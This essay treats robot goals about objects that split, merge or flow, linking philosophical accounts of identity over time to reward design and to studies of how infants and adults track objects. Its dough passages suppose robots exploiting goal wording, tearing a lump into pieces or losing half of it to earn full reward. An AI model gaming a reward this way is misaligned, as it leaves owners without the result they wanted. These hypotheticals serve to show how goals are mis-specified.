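# Goals about objects that split, merge, deform or flow

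## What a goal about an object refers to, and how the reference can fail

A goal about an object refers to a particular thing and sets a condition on it, such as keeping the vase intact, moving the dough to the tray or folding the shirt. People give such goals to each other, and now also to robots and software agents. This rarely causes problems while the object stays in one piece and is easy to recognise. But vases shatter, dough tears, water runs into other water, and a table comes apart into boards and screws. After a change like that, it can be unclear which of the resulting things the goal is about, and so whether anyone has achieved it. Philosophers have worked on the underlying puzzle, called identity over time, since antiquity. It is now also a practical problem for people who build machines, because they have to write the goal in a form that a program can check.

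### Goals as scores

Much of the work on machine goals uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical scores. A *state* is a full description, within the agent's model, of the world at one moment. An *action* is something the agent can do that may change the state. A *reward* is the number the agent gets for what it has just experienced. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has seen and done so far. *Discounting* multiplies a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now.

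In these terms, the simplest kind of goal is a function that gives every state of the model a score, and the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, also describe an older form from classical planning, where a goal is a test that each state either passes or fails. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, use a richer form, writing goals as small programs that run over a whole record of states and actions and return a degree of success. The difference matters for goals about objects because a test on the present state can detect a 300 g lump on the tray, but not where the lump came from, unless the state carries a label with that information.

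Abel and Ho also separate the form of a goal from its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because doubling every reward would leave every choice unchanged. On their account, the numbers get their meaning from the ranking of policies they produce. So two readings of an ambiguous order are different goals if they rank at least one pair of policies differently, even if the readings sound similar.

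All of this assumes that the agent's model already contains vases and lumps. The set of things, properties and relations in an agent's model is its *ontology*, which the agent must either be given or work out. In BEHAVIOR's *floors-jpldmi*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of simulated household objects, the floor of a storage room is already one object with one bounding box. A robot in a real room, by contrast, starts with raw signals from cameras and laser scanners. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot turns these signals into information about shapes and kinds of things before it plans. The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026) works out its own objects, types, properties and relations from what it observes, and tracks its uncertainty about the objects.

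There may not be a single right answer for such an agent to find. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues that living creatures typically have no ground-truth description of states, because the useful description depends on the creature's current goal. A baker needs to tell lumps of dough apart when shaping rolls, but needs only their total weight when checking whether there is enough for a loaf.

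### Counting things and following them

*Individuation* means dividing the world into countable things, so that it is clear where one ends and another begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* gives the logician Gottlob Frege's standard example. What lies on the table is one deck or fifty-two cards, and nobody can count it before choosing whether to count decks or cards. *Identity over time*, a separate matter, holds when a thing at one moment and a thing at a later moment are the same thing. Gallois and Kurtsal (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time*, distinguish it from exact resemblance. Two new vases from one mould may be exactly alike but are still two vases, and a vase is still the same vase after someone paints it blue.

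An *identity criterion* is a rule for deciding such questions. Many philosophers hold that the rule depends on the kind of thing involved, which is named by a *sortal*. A sortal is a word, such as "vase", for a kind whose members can be counted and which determines what changes they can survive.

Objects can be told apart at one moment without settling their identity over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, for counting the lumps on a table right now, it usually suffices that they lie in entirely separate places, which gives no guidance about earlier or later moments. Two lumps can therefore be correctly detected in a camera image without establishing which of them was there a minute ago. The word "lump" doesn't help much either. Half a vase is not a vase, but half a rock is a rock, and dough is like rock in this respect, so when a lump of dough is torn in two,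 the old description fits both pieces.

### When the world changes and when only the model changes

Reference can fail because something happened to the thing. Five household cases cover most of the ways.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water on the way. Turner's *Worrying about the Vase* starts from this example. If the vase breaks, the robot's model of the room contains a dozen shards where it used to contain one vase. Someone then has to decide whether "the vase" refers to all of the shards, to the biggest, or to nothing.

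A bucket of water raises a different difficulty because water is *stuff*, which people measure rather than count. Once it is poured into a pond, there is no boundary around the part that came from the bucket. A lump of dough can tear, and two lumps can merge. A shirt normally stays in one connected piece as it moves (psychologists call this *cohesion*), so it is comparatively easy to follow, but its shape changes so much that "folded" is hard to define. A flat-pack table begins as a box of parts, when the table the goal is about doesn't exist yet, and an owner who moves house may turn it back into parts.

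Reference can also fail when the agent's model changes but the world does not. Someone who has treated a floor as one object may come to see it as many tiles, and the new description then has no separate entry for "the floor". *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a more drastic case. An agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of holding a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined through the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The region has not changed, but the agent can no longer compute its score. De Blanc calls it an *ontological crisis* when an agent's model changes so that its goal is no longer well defined. He also proposed a way to translate the scores into the new model. People can go through something similar.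 An example on LessWrong is a believer who loses faith in God and finds that old aims no longer make sense.

The crisis can be less severe. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats changes in the level of detail as one broad class in a family of problems that differ in difficulty and need different remedies. That class includes the tiles but arguably not the atoms.

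Both problems differ from simple factual error. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone's goal is well defined, so correcting the map would fix the problem, but correcting a factual error would not settle what to do about a vase in shards.

An agent may struggle to tell whether an object has split or was never a single object. Suppose its list of objects had one lump of dough a second ago and now has two. The dough may have torn, or a better view may have revealed a gap between two lumps that were touching all along. The new list is the same in both cases, but in the second there was never a single lump for the order to refer to.

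### The torn dough

A robot receives the order "move the dough to the tray" when a 500 g lump of dough is on the table. As the robot lifts it, the lump tears into pieces of 300 g and 200 g. The larger piece reaches the tray and the smaller one stays on the table. People who agree on the weight and location of each piece could still disagree about whether the robot has carried out the order.

If "the dough" refers to whichever piece is largest, the goal is met. If it refers to every piece, the goal is unmet. If it refers to the amount, the goal is 60% met, because 300 of 500 g have arrived. If it refers to the lump that lay on the table, and that lump stopped existing when it tore, the goal is void because there is nothing left for the condition to apply to.

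There is an argument for that last reading, though it can look pedantic. Gallois and Kurtsal discuss an amoeba that divides in two. If each offspring were the same amoeba as the original, the offspring would have to be the same amoeba as each other, and they plainly aren't. For the same reason, the two pieces of dough can't both be the original lump. One could favour the larger piece, but a 60/40 tear is a weak reason to do so, and after a 50/50 tear neither piece is larger.

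The readings also come apart for other outcomes of the same tear.

| "The dough" refers to | Only the 300 g piece arrives | Only the 200 g piece arrives | Both arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| the largest piece | met | unmet | met |
| every piece | unmet | unmet | met |
| the amount | 60% met | 40% met | 100% met |
| the original lump, which no longer exists | void | void | void |

These are different goals by Abel and Ho's test, because they lead to different behaviour. Suppose the robot has delivered the 300 g piece, a trip back for the rest would take ten steps, and the discount factor is 0.9 as before. If fully meeting a goal earns a reward of 1, the trip adds a discounted reward of 0 on the largest-piece reading, about 0.35 on the every-piece reading, and about 0.14 if reward is proportional to the amount delivered (0.4 times 0.35). If the robot incurs a penalty of 0.2 for time and energy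 when it sets out, it goes back only if it has the every-piece goal.

A robot told to deliver the largest piece of a 500 g lump of dough could tear it into nine pieces of 49 g and one of 59 g, deliver the 59 g piece, and get a full score with 12% of the dough. The phrase "largest piece" is also ambiguous. Suppose the lump instead tears into 300 g and 200 g, and the robot delivers the 300 g piece to a tray, where it tears again into 160 g and 140 g. If "largest piece" means the larger part at each tear, it refers to the 160 g piece on the tray, and the goal is met. If it means the heaviest piece now, it refers to the 200 g piece still on the table, and the goal is unmet. A reward that depends only on the most recent state (a *Markov* reward) can express the second rule, but it can express the first only if the state records which piece tore from which.

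The every-piece reading is the strictest, perhaps too strict, since a 2 g smear on the table counts as a piece and makes the goal fail. The smear makes little difference on the amount reading, but that reading must specify whether the amount has to come from the original dough. If any 500 g of dough will do, the robot can fetch 200 g from the refrigerator and reach 100%. This is an *identity-free criterion*, a condition that can be checked without deciding whether anything is the same object as before. It suits a baker who wants bread, unless the baker spent two days on that particular sourdough.

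The void reading needs a convention for what a program returns when the original lump no longer exists. The test "everything that is the original lump is on the tray" is true in standard logic when there is no such lump, so a robot could pass it by tearing the dough and delivering nothing. The test "there is an original lump, and it is on the tray" is false in the same situation. This test gives a robot good reason to lift the dough gently, but no reason to deliver any of it after a tear.

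Merging causes the reverse problem. A robot is told to move a 300 g lump of dough to the tray and leave a 200 g lump behind, but the two stick together and it carries all 500 g across. On one reading the goal is fully met, because all the dough that was supposed to move has moved, and on another it has failed, because 200 g that should have stayed moved too. If both lumps ceased to exist when they merged, the order is void again. Cutting the dough apart doesn't restore the original situation either. After thorough kneading, a 300 g portion has the right weight but contains about 180 g of the dough that was supposed to move and 120 g of the dough that was supposed to stay.

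### The parts of an object goal

The disagreements about the dough have four sources, and a complete goal about an object has to settle each of them.

- A **referent**: the thing or stuff that the goal is about at the moment someone gives the order, here the 500 g on the table.
- A **way of following it**: how to get from that referent to something in a later state, whether by an unbroken path through space, by a label, or by keeping track of the matter.
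- A **condition**: what has to be true of whatever the following turns up, such as being on the tray, wholly or in some proportion.
- A **rule for splits and merges**: what the goal is about when one thing has become several, or several have become one.

Let *r* be the referent, *h* the history since the order, and *F*(*r*, *h*) the collection of present things that count as *r*. The condition *c* turns that collection into a score, so the goal is *c*(*F*(*r*, *h*)). The rule for splits and merges determines what *F* returns when *r* has torn or fused. For the torn dough, *F* returns only the 300 g piece on the largest-piece reading, nothing on the void reading, and both pieces on the every-piece reading. It also returns both pieces on the amount reading, at least for someone who cares about that particular dough. These last two readings differ only in the condition. On the every-piece reading,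 *c* depends on whether all of the dough is on the tray, and on the amount reading it depends on how much of it is. So two people can disagree about whether the robot succeeded while agreeing about what "the dough" is.

The importance of each part varies by case. Following the shirt is seldom the problem, and nearly all the difficulty is in the condition. With the water, *F* may have no separate thing to return, only a share of a pond. The flat-pack table is awkward from the start because *r* doesn't exist yet when the order to build it arrives.

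## Philosophical accounts of when a changed object is still the same object

Most philosophical work on identity over time bears on *F*, the function that takes the original thing and its history and returns whatever counts as that thing now. Philosophers rarely connected this question to goals, but their answers can be read as rival proposals for *F*. Several of them would lead a robot to do different things with the same broken vase.

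### The kind of thing decides

John Locke gave an influential early answer in the 1690s, in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He argues that a mass of joined atoms stays the same mass as long as the same atoms stay joined, however much they are rearranged, but becomes a different mass if a single atom is added or removed. But an oak stays the same oak as it grows from a seedling, loses branches and replaces its particles, because its parts carry on one continuous life. Locke compares a living body with a watch, whose parts are organised for a purpose. He thinks the standard of sameness has to suit the idea that a word stands for, and he blames most of the puzzles about identity on careless use of names.

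By the standard for masses, a lump of dough stays the same object however much it is kneaded, but not if it loses a 2 g smear, even though a baker would still call it the same dough. The standard for oaks allows far more change, but it applies to living things, which vases and tables are not. The watch is the nearest model for household objects, since it is defined by parts arranged in a certain way for a certain use.

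In *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, Wiggins (1967) argued that for any claim that *a* is the same as *b*, there must be an answer to the question "the same what?". The answer names a sortal, which has to settle how to pick the thing out, how to tell it from its surroundings, how to recognise it later, and what changes it can survive. "Object" and "thing" are too general to settle these questions. Someone asked to follow "that object" across a kitchen wouldn't know whether to follow the cup, the handle or the tea.

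Wiggins does not require that a sortal always make counting possible. The Pope's crown is made of crowns, so there is no definite answer to how many crowns are on the Pope's head, but it can still be clear whether today's crown is the same one as yesterday's. An agent may therefore be able to follow one object of a kind even when it couldn't list every object of that kind.

### "Intact vase" as a phase

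Some sortals apply to a thing for only part of its existence. Wiggins's example is John Doe, a schoolboy who grows up to be Lord Mayor of London. "Boy" is a *phase sortal* because Doe stops being a boy without ceasing to exist. "Human being" is what Wiggins calls a *substance concept*, which applies to Doe throughout his life. A phase sortal is a substance concept with a restriction added, so "boy" means roughly a human being who is male and immature.

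"Intact vase" has the same structure, which is useful for stating goals. A cracked vase is no longer an intact vase, but it is still a vase. The instruction "keep the vase intact" therefore contains two conditions, that the vase continue to exist and that it stay in its intact phase, and these can carry different penalties (say, 1 for a crack and 10 for destruction). A thing can also return to some phases, as when a politician becomes a cabinet minister for a second time or a shirt is folded again each week.

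It is hard to decide which word names a phase and which names the thing that lasts. If "assembled table" is a phase of something that also exists as a stack of boards and screws, a robot ordered to preserve the table can take it apart and still obey. If "table" is a substance sortal that covers only assembled tables, taking it apart destroys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar uncertainty about a car that someone turns into a boat. One thing may exist first as a car and then as a boat, or the car may be gone. Philosophers also disagree about how general a substance sortal should be, such as "dog" or "animal", and Wiggins never gives a definite example of the most basic kind. Phase sortals therefore provide a good format for a goal, but whoever writes the goal must still decide which term names the phase and which names the substance.

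### The same china but a different jug

Peter Geach took the more radical view that "x is identical with y" is an incomplete expression, because it leaves open the question "the same what?" (quoted in Alston and Bennett, *Identity and Cardinality*, 1984). On his view, things can only be the same *F*, for some general term *F*, and two things can be the same *F* but different *G*s. In one of his examples, the same gold is first a statue and later a great number of coins. Likewise, a heap of fragments could be the same china as last week's jug without being the same jug.

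This would be convenient for anyone writing goals, because the choice of *F* would settle whether a changed object is still the same. Wiggins agrees that a sortal is needed but argues that Geach's combination is impossible under Leibniz's Law, the principle that if *a* and *b* are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other.

1. Suppose *a* and *b* are the same *F*, and *a* is also a *G*.
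2. Then *a* is the same *G* as itself.
3. So "*a* is the same *G* as it" is true of *a*.
4. By Leibniz's Law, that is true of *b* as well, so *a* and *b* are the same *G*.

Wiggins imagines a guest who glues the fragments of a broken jug together as a coffee pot. If the jug were identical with the collection of fragments, and the collection with the coffee pot, the jug would be identical with the coffee pot. But the coffee pot began to exist only when the guest glued it, after the jug was gone, and one thing can't have two life histories. Wiggins concludes that the jug was *made of* the fragments, much as a soufflé is made of eggs and milk. This relation, called *constitution*, explains why it sounds right to call the jug and the coffee pot "the same china" even though they are different objects.

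Geach's defenders can reply by restricting Leibniz's Law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) offers a mathematical parallel. Two whole numbers are congruent modulo 3 if their difference is a multiple of 3, as with 2 and 11. The relation respects addition and multiplication, so congruent numbers are interchangeable for some purposes, but 2 is even and 11 is odd. Similarly, if a jug is "the same china" as something else, the two might share a chemical composition but not the ability to hold water. Geach's defenders would still have to specify which properties must be shared, and the encyclopedia reports little systematic work on the question. *Relativizing identity* (Molto, 2019) defends relative identity against the charge that it cannot make sense of basic semantic notions.

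The two sides agree that the china is still there and the jug isn't, but they would suggest different ways of keeping records. A program that files the jug and the heap under one identifier will, unless someone adds exceptions, transfer everything recorded about the jug to the heap, including that it holds a litre of milk. A separate entry for each, joined by a "made of" link, avoids this. That seems to me a practical point in Wiggins's favour, whatever the right theory of identity is.

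### The statue and the clay

The constitution view also has a drawback, which a standard puzzle illustrates. On Monday, Jones buys a piece of clay and makes a statue from it. On Tuesday, she squeezes the statue into a ball and makes another statue from the same clay. On Wednesday, she replaces part of the second statue with fresh clay and throws the old part away. The second statue presumably survives this change, but the original piece of clay presumably doesn't, because it has lost a part.

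If the clay was identical with the first statue on Monday and with the second on Tuesday, then the two statues were identical, which they were not. Wiggins would treat the clay and the statue as two things in the same place at the same time. Locke had already allowed this for things of different kinds, such as an oak and the mass of matter that makes it up. Kaufman, in *Locke on Individuation and the Corpuscular Basis of Kinds*, argues that Locke cannot consistently allow this, because he also holds that kinds are abstract ideas based on similarities. A more common objection is that there is only one physical object there, not two.

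David Lewis proposed an account that needs only one object. On his view, the meaning of "could survive squeezing" depends on how the speaker refers to the object. If the speaker calls it "the clay", we compare it with other possible pieces of clay, some of them squashed. If the speaker calls it "the statue", we compare it with possible statues. So "the clay could survive squeezing" can be true and "the statue could survive squeezing" false, even though both describe the same object.

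Whether the plinth holds one object or two matters less for a goal than whether the robot is told to preserve the statue or the piece of clay, because the two instructions allow different changes. To preserve the statue, the robot may replace an arm with new clay but may not squash it, and the reverse is true for the piece of clay. Pointing at the plinth and telling the robot to preserve "that" doesn't settle which changes are allowed.

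### When one thing becomes two

Wiggins holds that when an amoeba divides, neither offspring is the original, since they can't both be. He adds that it would be unsatisfactory to reject both merely to avoid a contradiction, so there ought to be an independent reason why each one is not the original. He tests this by imagining the division with one of the offspring invisible. An observer would see half of an amoeba vanish, and what remained would not have continued the original in the required way.

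In Robert Nozick's *closest continuer* theory, whether a later thing is the same object as an earlier one depends on what other candidates exist. A later thing is a *continuer* of an earlier one if the earlier thing's properties produced or explain its own. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, explains that closeness is measured along several weighted dimensions, such as matter and function. The closest continuer is the original, but if two tie for closest, neither is. Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, notes that Nozick also requires the closest continuer to be close *enough*.

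That condition improves on the "largest piece" reading of the torn dough. If only matter counts and the threshold is half, the 300 g piece still qualifies, but a robot that tears the lump into ten small pieces gets no credit for delivering the biggest. The theory doesn't specify a threshold, so the writer of the goal would have to choose one.

Making identity depend on rivals has a stranger consequence. Suppose the lump tears into two pieces of exactly 250 g. The halves tie, so the dough no longer exists. But if one half falls into the fire as the lump tears, the other has no rival, and it counts as the dough if the threshold is half. A robot rewarded for delivering "the dough" would therefore do better by losing half of it than by keeping both halves on the table. On Wiggins's account, the fire makes no difference because half of the lump is not enough to be the lump, whether or not the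 other half survives.

Derek Parfit thought philosophers put too much weight on personal identity. In his view, if a person split into two people who each fully continued the original's mental life, the original person would no longer exist, but everything worth caring about would survive. Nozick also thought the person could reasonably care about both branches, even though neither is strictly the same person as the original. The point is easier to accept for possessions. If Ann's shirt tears in two, she owns both halves, and returning both fully carries out the instruction "Give Ann back what is hers", even if the shirt itself no longer exists.

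Lewis and Theodore Sider are among the best-known defenders of *temporal parts*, the view that objects extend through time as well as space. On this view, a lump of dough is never wholly present at one moment, and the lump before noon and the lump after noon are two parts of a longer-lasting object. Lewis treats an even tear as involving two such objects that shared all their parts until the tear, like two roads that run together for a mile before they fork. This breaks no logical rule, because the two objects were never identical. But "the dough" then had two candidate referents from the start, although nobody could have told them apart before the tear. If only one half reaches the tray, the order is met for one candidate and unmet for the other.

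Sider prefers the name to refer only to the present stage. That stage "will be on the tray" if a suitable later stage is on the tray. Suppose the dough tears in half and a robot delivers one half to the tray, leaving the other on the table. Before the tear, it was true both that the dough would be on the tray and that it would be on the table. If the robot had been told to put the dough on the tray and to leave none of it on the table, it would have succeeded at the first and failed at the second, which seems a fair description.

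Van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, calls the idea of temporal parts unintelligible and insists that the cat he took to the vet is the same cat he later stroked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the usual objections mostly assert what defenders of temporal parts deny. For a robot, temporal parts are like entries in a log, one per moment, and an object is a way of grouping those entries. The entries can be grouped in a great many ways, so the robot still needs a rule to pick the grouping the speaker meant. The rule for grouping stages of a lump may differ from the rule for stages of a vase, so the question "the same what?" still has to be answered.

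### Repairs, spare parts and gaps

Plutarch reports that Athenian philosophers argued over whether the ship of Theseus was still the same ship after its planks had been replaced one after another. Thomas Hobbes made the case harder by supposing that someone kept the old planks and reassembled them in the same order. The repaired ship and the reassembled ship then each have a claim to be the ship of Theseus.

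Wiggins favours the repaired ship because it has an unbroken path through space and time from the original. He also warns against a made-up kind such as "ship or plank-collection", which would let one thing coincide with both later ships. With Nozick's method, the answer depends on the weights. Suppose unbroken continuity of matter has weight *w* and unbroken continuity of working structure has weight 1 − *w*. The reassembled ship scores *w* and the repaired ship scores 1 − *w*, so the reassembled ship is the original if *w* is 0.6, the repaired ship is if *w* is 0.4, and neither is if *w* is 0.5. Cooper thinks equal weights are arguably right for ships. In that case, whether the repaired ship at sea is still the original depends on whether someone has reassembled the old planks on shore, and a captain ordered to bring "the ship" home might need to find that out.

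Continuity of path isn't obviously the right tiebreaker either. People ordinarily treat a rifle as the same rifle after a soldier takes it apart and reassembles it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, with a new sandal and a worn-out one, each made of a sole and a strap. Suppose someone swaps the straps and then the soles. After the first swap, each sandal seems to survive with a replaced strap. If replacing one part never destroys a sandal, then after the second swap the sandal made entirely of new parts is "the old sandal, refurbished". It is much more natural to say that someone has taken both sandals apart and reassembled them.

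One proposed remedy is to compare each sandal with a fixed original instead of with its previous stage. For things with three parts, the rule could be that two things count as the same, relative to a given original, if each differs from that original by at most one part. This stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. A designer can easily write the rule into a goal by listing the table's original parts and checking the table against that list, so replacing a screw every month would eventually stop counting as preserving the table. The drawback is that a carefully maintained ship will eventually fail the test, even though its owners may have wanted exactly that maintenance.

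Taking an object apart also raises the question of whether it still exists while it is in pieces. Locke held that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence. Wiggins likewise treats it as absurd that a building could exist again after ceasing to exist. On these principles, a rebuilt table is the original only if the original still existed as a stack of boards. Anyone who finds that odd can allow things to exist intermittently, or accept that the rebuilt table is a new one. An order to have the table ready by Friday may require only that the rebuilt table count as the original, but an order never to let the table go out of existence requires deciding whether it exists while it is in pieces.

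### Whether the parts make up anything at all

So far the question has been which later thing is the vase. Van Inwagen raised a prior question, which he called the *Special Composition Question*: what would someone have to do to separate things to make them compose something?

Van Inwagen rejects the view that objects make up a new object whenever they are in contact. It seems plausible that stacking wooden blocks can bring a model cathedral into existence, but he objects that when two people shake hands, no new object comes into existence with the two of them as its parts. If one did, it would raise awkward questions about whether the same object returned at their next handshake, or when one person's elbow touched the other's knee. He also rejects the view that objects make up a new object when they are fastened together, as a nut is to a bolt, so that most pushes and pulls would not separate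 them undamaged.

Van Inwagen later gave his own answer, which Sider (1993) reports in *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk*. Things compose something only if their activity constitutes a life, or if there is just one of them. In *Material Beings*, van Inwagen accepts that visible inanimate objects therefore do not strictly exist. On his view, there are cats and oaks, but where people see a vase there are only particles arranged like a vase.

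At the opposite extreme, *universalists* hold that any things at all compose something. On their view, the sum of the vase's fragments exists before and after the break, which only changes it from connected to scattered. On the common-sense view, which lies between the two extremes, vases exist but handshake-objects do not. Silva explains in *Ordinary Objects and Series-Style Answers to the Special Composition Question* that this middle position seems to require a "series-style" answer, which gives different conditions for different sorts of things. Van Inwagen, as Silva reports, argues that such answers are logically impossible. A household robot's catalogue of objects is likely to closely resemble a series-style answer, but a catalogue can be useful without describing what ultimately exists, so this does not refute van Inwagen.

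Even on his view, orders about vases still make sense, because "keep the vase intact" can be reworded as "keep these particles in a vase-like arrangement". Dropping the word "these" would let a robot satisfy the order with a replica, but keeping it means the order must allow for particles that rub off when someone dusts the shelf.

### The same four accidents under each account

Suppose an owner tells a removal robot to bring a vase, a shirt and a table to a new flat. All the material arrives, but not always in its original condition. The table below gives the answer each account supports when the owner asks whether the original thing has arrived. Where an account leaves something for the speaker to decide, the entry states what the answer depends on.

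| Account | Vase shattered | Vase shattered, then reglued | Shirt torn into equal halves | Table dismantled and rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortal dependence (Wiggins) | No, only the china it was made of | Only if the vase still existed in pieces | No, neither half is the shirt | Only if the table still existed in pieces |
| Relative identity (Geach) | Same china, but not the same vase | Same china, and the same vase if the standard for vases allows repair | Same cloth, but not the same shirt | Same wood, and the same table if the standard for tables allows rebuilding |
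| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Only if the shards are close enough | Yes, if the repair is close enough | No, because the halves tie | Yes, since it has no rival |
| Temporal parts (Lewis, Sider) | Only if "the vase" covers its later stages as shards | Yes, if "the vase" covers stages on both sides of the break | Yes for each half, if half a shirt can continue a shirt; otherwise no | Yes, if "the table" covers stages on both sides of the gap |
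| Only living things have parts (van Inwagen) | There was no vase; the particles arrive scattered | The particles arrive in nearly their old arrangement | The particles arrive as two pieces of cloth | The particles arrive in their old arrangement |

These differences would affect what a robot does with a broken vase. Suppose the robot breaks the vase on the stairs, can earn 1 point for delivering the original, and would spend 0.3 points' worth of effort on gluing. If its *F* follows Nozick and the repaired vase is close enough to the original, gluing brings a net gain of 0.7 points. If its *F* follows Wiggins, with a strict reading of "vase" on which the vase ceased to exist on the stairs, gluing earns nothing and the robot leaves the shards where they are. Most owners would probably want the repair, which is a reason to avoid the strict reading in such an order, but weak evidence about what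 vases are.

The accounts would differ further if the shirt tore unevenly. A piece with 80% of the cloth, both sleeves and the collar might be close enough to the original for Nozick. Wiggins could agree, since a shirt can lose a strip of cloth and still be a shirt. If the larger piece had only 55% of the cloth, they could easily disagree, because Nozick requires only that a piece be close enough to the original and closer than any other piece, while Wiggins requires that it would have counted as the shirt even if the rest had vanished.

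### What the name of a kind leaves open

Calling an object a "vase" rather than "that thing" gives the robot criteria for whether it is still the same object. A vase can survive being moved or painted but not being ground into powder, and matching the weight of the china isn't enough to show that it survived. The word "vase" also rules out comparisons that nobody intended, such as checking whether every atom is still present.

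A vase can lose a chip, then a handle, then most of its neck, and the meaning of "vase" sets no exact point at which it stops being one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case. If exactly the same birds fly over a lake on two days, they are the same flock, and if none of the birds are the same, it is a different flock, but the meaning of "flock" doesn't settle the matter when most of the birds are the same. Kinds defined by function have the same problem, since a vase with a hairline crack may still hold dried flowers but leak water.

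A name does not always show which kind of object the speaker has in mind. Wiggins discusses a case, suggested by Geach's view, in which London fog erodes Cleopatra's Needle, the stone obelisk on the Embankment, and workmen patch it with concrete until no stone is left. If the name refers to a stone, the Needle no longer exists. If it refers to a monument, the Needle may have survived the repairs. If it means "whatever suitable object marks this spot", a different obelisk could take over the name, much as a new president takes over an office.

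Household orders have the same ambiguity. "Make sure the vase is in the hall when the guests arrive" could refer to a particular heirloom or to any vase. If a robot smashes the heirloom and puts a similar vase in the hall before the guests arrive, it has carried out the order in the second sense but can no longer do so in the first. Both objects are vases, so the robot can't tell which sense the owner meant from the kind of object named.

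## How people judge sameness after splitting, pouring and reshaping

The word "vase" doesn't settle whether an owner would accept a repaired vase, or a large piece of one, as the vase they asked for. People give the orders, so their judgements of sameness are evidence of what the orders mean. Psychologists have studied what people can follow by eye and what they say after thinking about a case, and the results don't always agree.

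### Infants and things that come apart

Wiggins argued that "the same" always needs an answer to "the same what?". In *Principles of Object Perception*, Spelke (1990) argues that people can nevertheless perceive objects without recognising their kind. Her evidence comes from infants, who know very few kinds. In a typical experiment, infants watch one display until their looking time drops by half, and then see two new displays. They look longer at whichever seems more different from the first. Four-month-olds who had watched a rod move behind a block, with only its ends showing, looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at one complete rod. They had apparently taken the two ends for a single object. They also took the visible parts of other objects for a single object, even when the parts differed in colour and texture, as long as the parts moved together.

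Spelke explains such results with four principles. Under one of them, cohesion, two visible surface points lie on the same object only if a connected surface links them the whole time the viewer is watching. The two halves of a torn lump of dough are therefore not one object. Spelke thinks adults keep this rule and add knowledge of kinds of object. If a neat, uniform shape splits and its parts move off in different directions, adults stop seeing one body, however well the parts match. Spelke's account doesn't refute Wiggins, because an infant can follow a vase across a room without having a view about whether a vase survives being glued.

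Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002), in *Objects are individuals but stuff doesn't count*, tested whether infants keep track of things that bend or flow. Each of 46 eight-month-olds saw a rigid cone coated in sand, a soft toy material covered in sand-coloured cloth, or real sand. At rest, all three looked much alike. An experimenter lowered or poured one onto a stage, hid it with a screen, and then added a second behind the screen. When the screen came down, the infants saw either one thing or two. Infants who had kept track of both should find a single thing odd and look at it longer, after allowing for any earlier preference. With the rigid cone, 14 of 16 infants shifted their preference towards the single object. Only 8 of 14 did so with the soft object, and 6 of 16 with sand.

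Two soft objects or two heaps of sand could have merged behind one screen, so a second experiment with 47 infants used a separate screen for each. The infants now succeeded with the soft object, and the result for the rigid cone was borderline (p = 0.06). They still failed with sand, looking for an average of 3.6 seconds whether there was one heap or two.

So infants seem to treat a shirt more like a vase than like water. *A world of things and stuff* (Hespos et al., 2025) discusses brain measurements by Paulun and colleagues that show a similar grouping. Activity differed between things and stuff, but not between rigid and squishy objects or between liquids and grains. Infants do know some things about stuff. For example, five-month-olds expect liquids to pour and sand to accumulate. But infants lose track of how many separate portions there are.

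An object's history also affects how well infants track it. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues describe experiments in which Chiang and Wynn showed eight-month-olds pyramids of blocks, took them apart into five pieces and rebuilt them. The infants then failed to track the pyramids behind screens, although they succeeded with identical-looking pyramids that had stayed whole.

Cheries reports in *Some surprising limits on infants’ persisting object representations* that simply splitting an object in half interferes with infants' ability to keep track of it. Cheries and colleagues adapted a task from *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, in which Feigenson, Carey and Hauser let infants of 10 and 12 months watch crackers go one at a time into two containers. In that original task, the infants crawled to the container with more when the choice was one against two or two against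 three, but not three against four. The adapted task used crackers that split. An infant who cared only about the amount of cracker should have been unaffected by the split, because breaking a cracker doesn't change how much there is to eat.

### What adults can follow

Adults easily see that something has split, but following it takes effort. Psychologists call the mind's temporary record of a visible thing an *object file*. The record stays with the thing as it moves and stores what the viewer has noticed about it. To test what happens to this record when the thing divides, researchers at Yale showed 36 undergraduates two circles, each with a letter inside. The letters disappeared and the circles began to move. In three quarters of the trials one circle gradually split into two, and in the rest it only changed course. A letter then appeared in one of the circles, and the student pressed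 a key to say whether it had been in either circle at the start. People normally respond faster when a letter returns to the circle that held it before, and the size of that advantage shows how well the record has survived.

Both halves of a split circle kept some of the advantage, but less than half as much as a circle that had only changed course. The other, unsplit circle lost its advantage, so the split seems to have used up resources normally used to track it. Perhaps the record goes to one half at random, which would average out to a weak advantage for each half over many trials, or perhaps both halves get a weakened copy. The response times showed no sign of the mixture of full and absent advantages that random choice would produce, but such mixtures are hard to detect. On either explanation, the visual system doesn't treat the original circle as simply gone, whereas Wiggins says that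 an amoeba ceases to exist when it divides.

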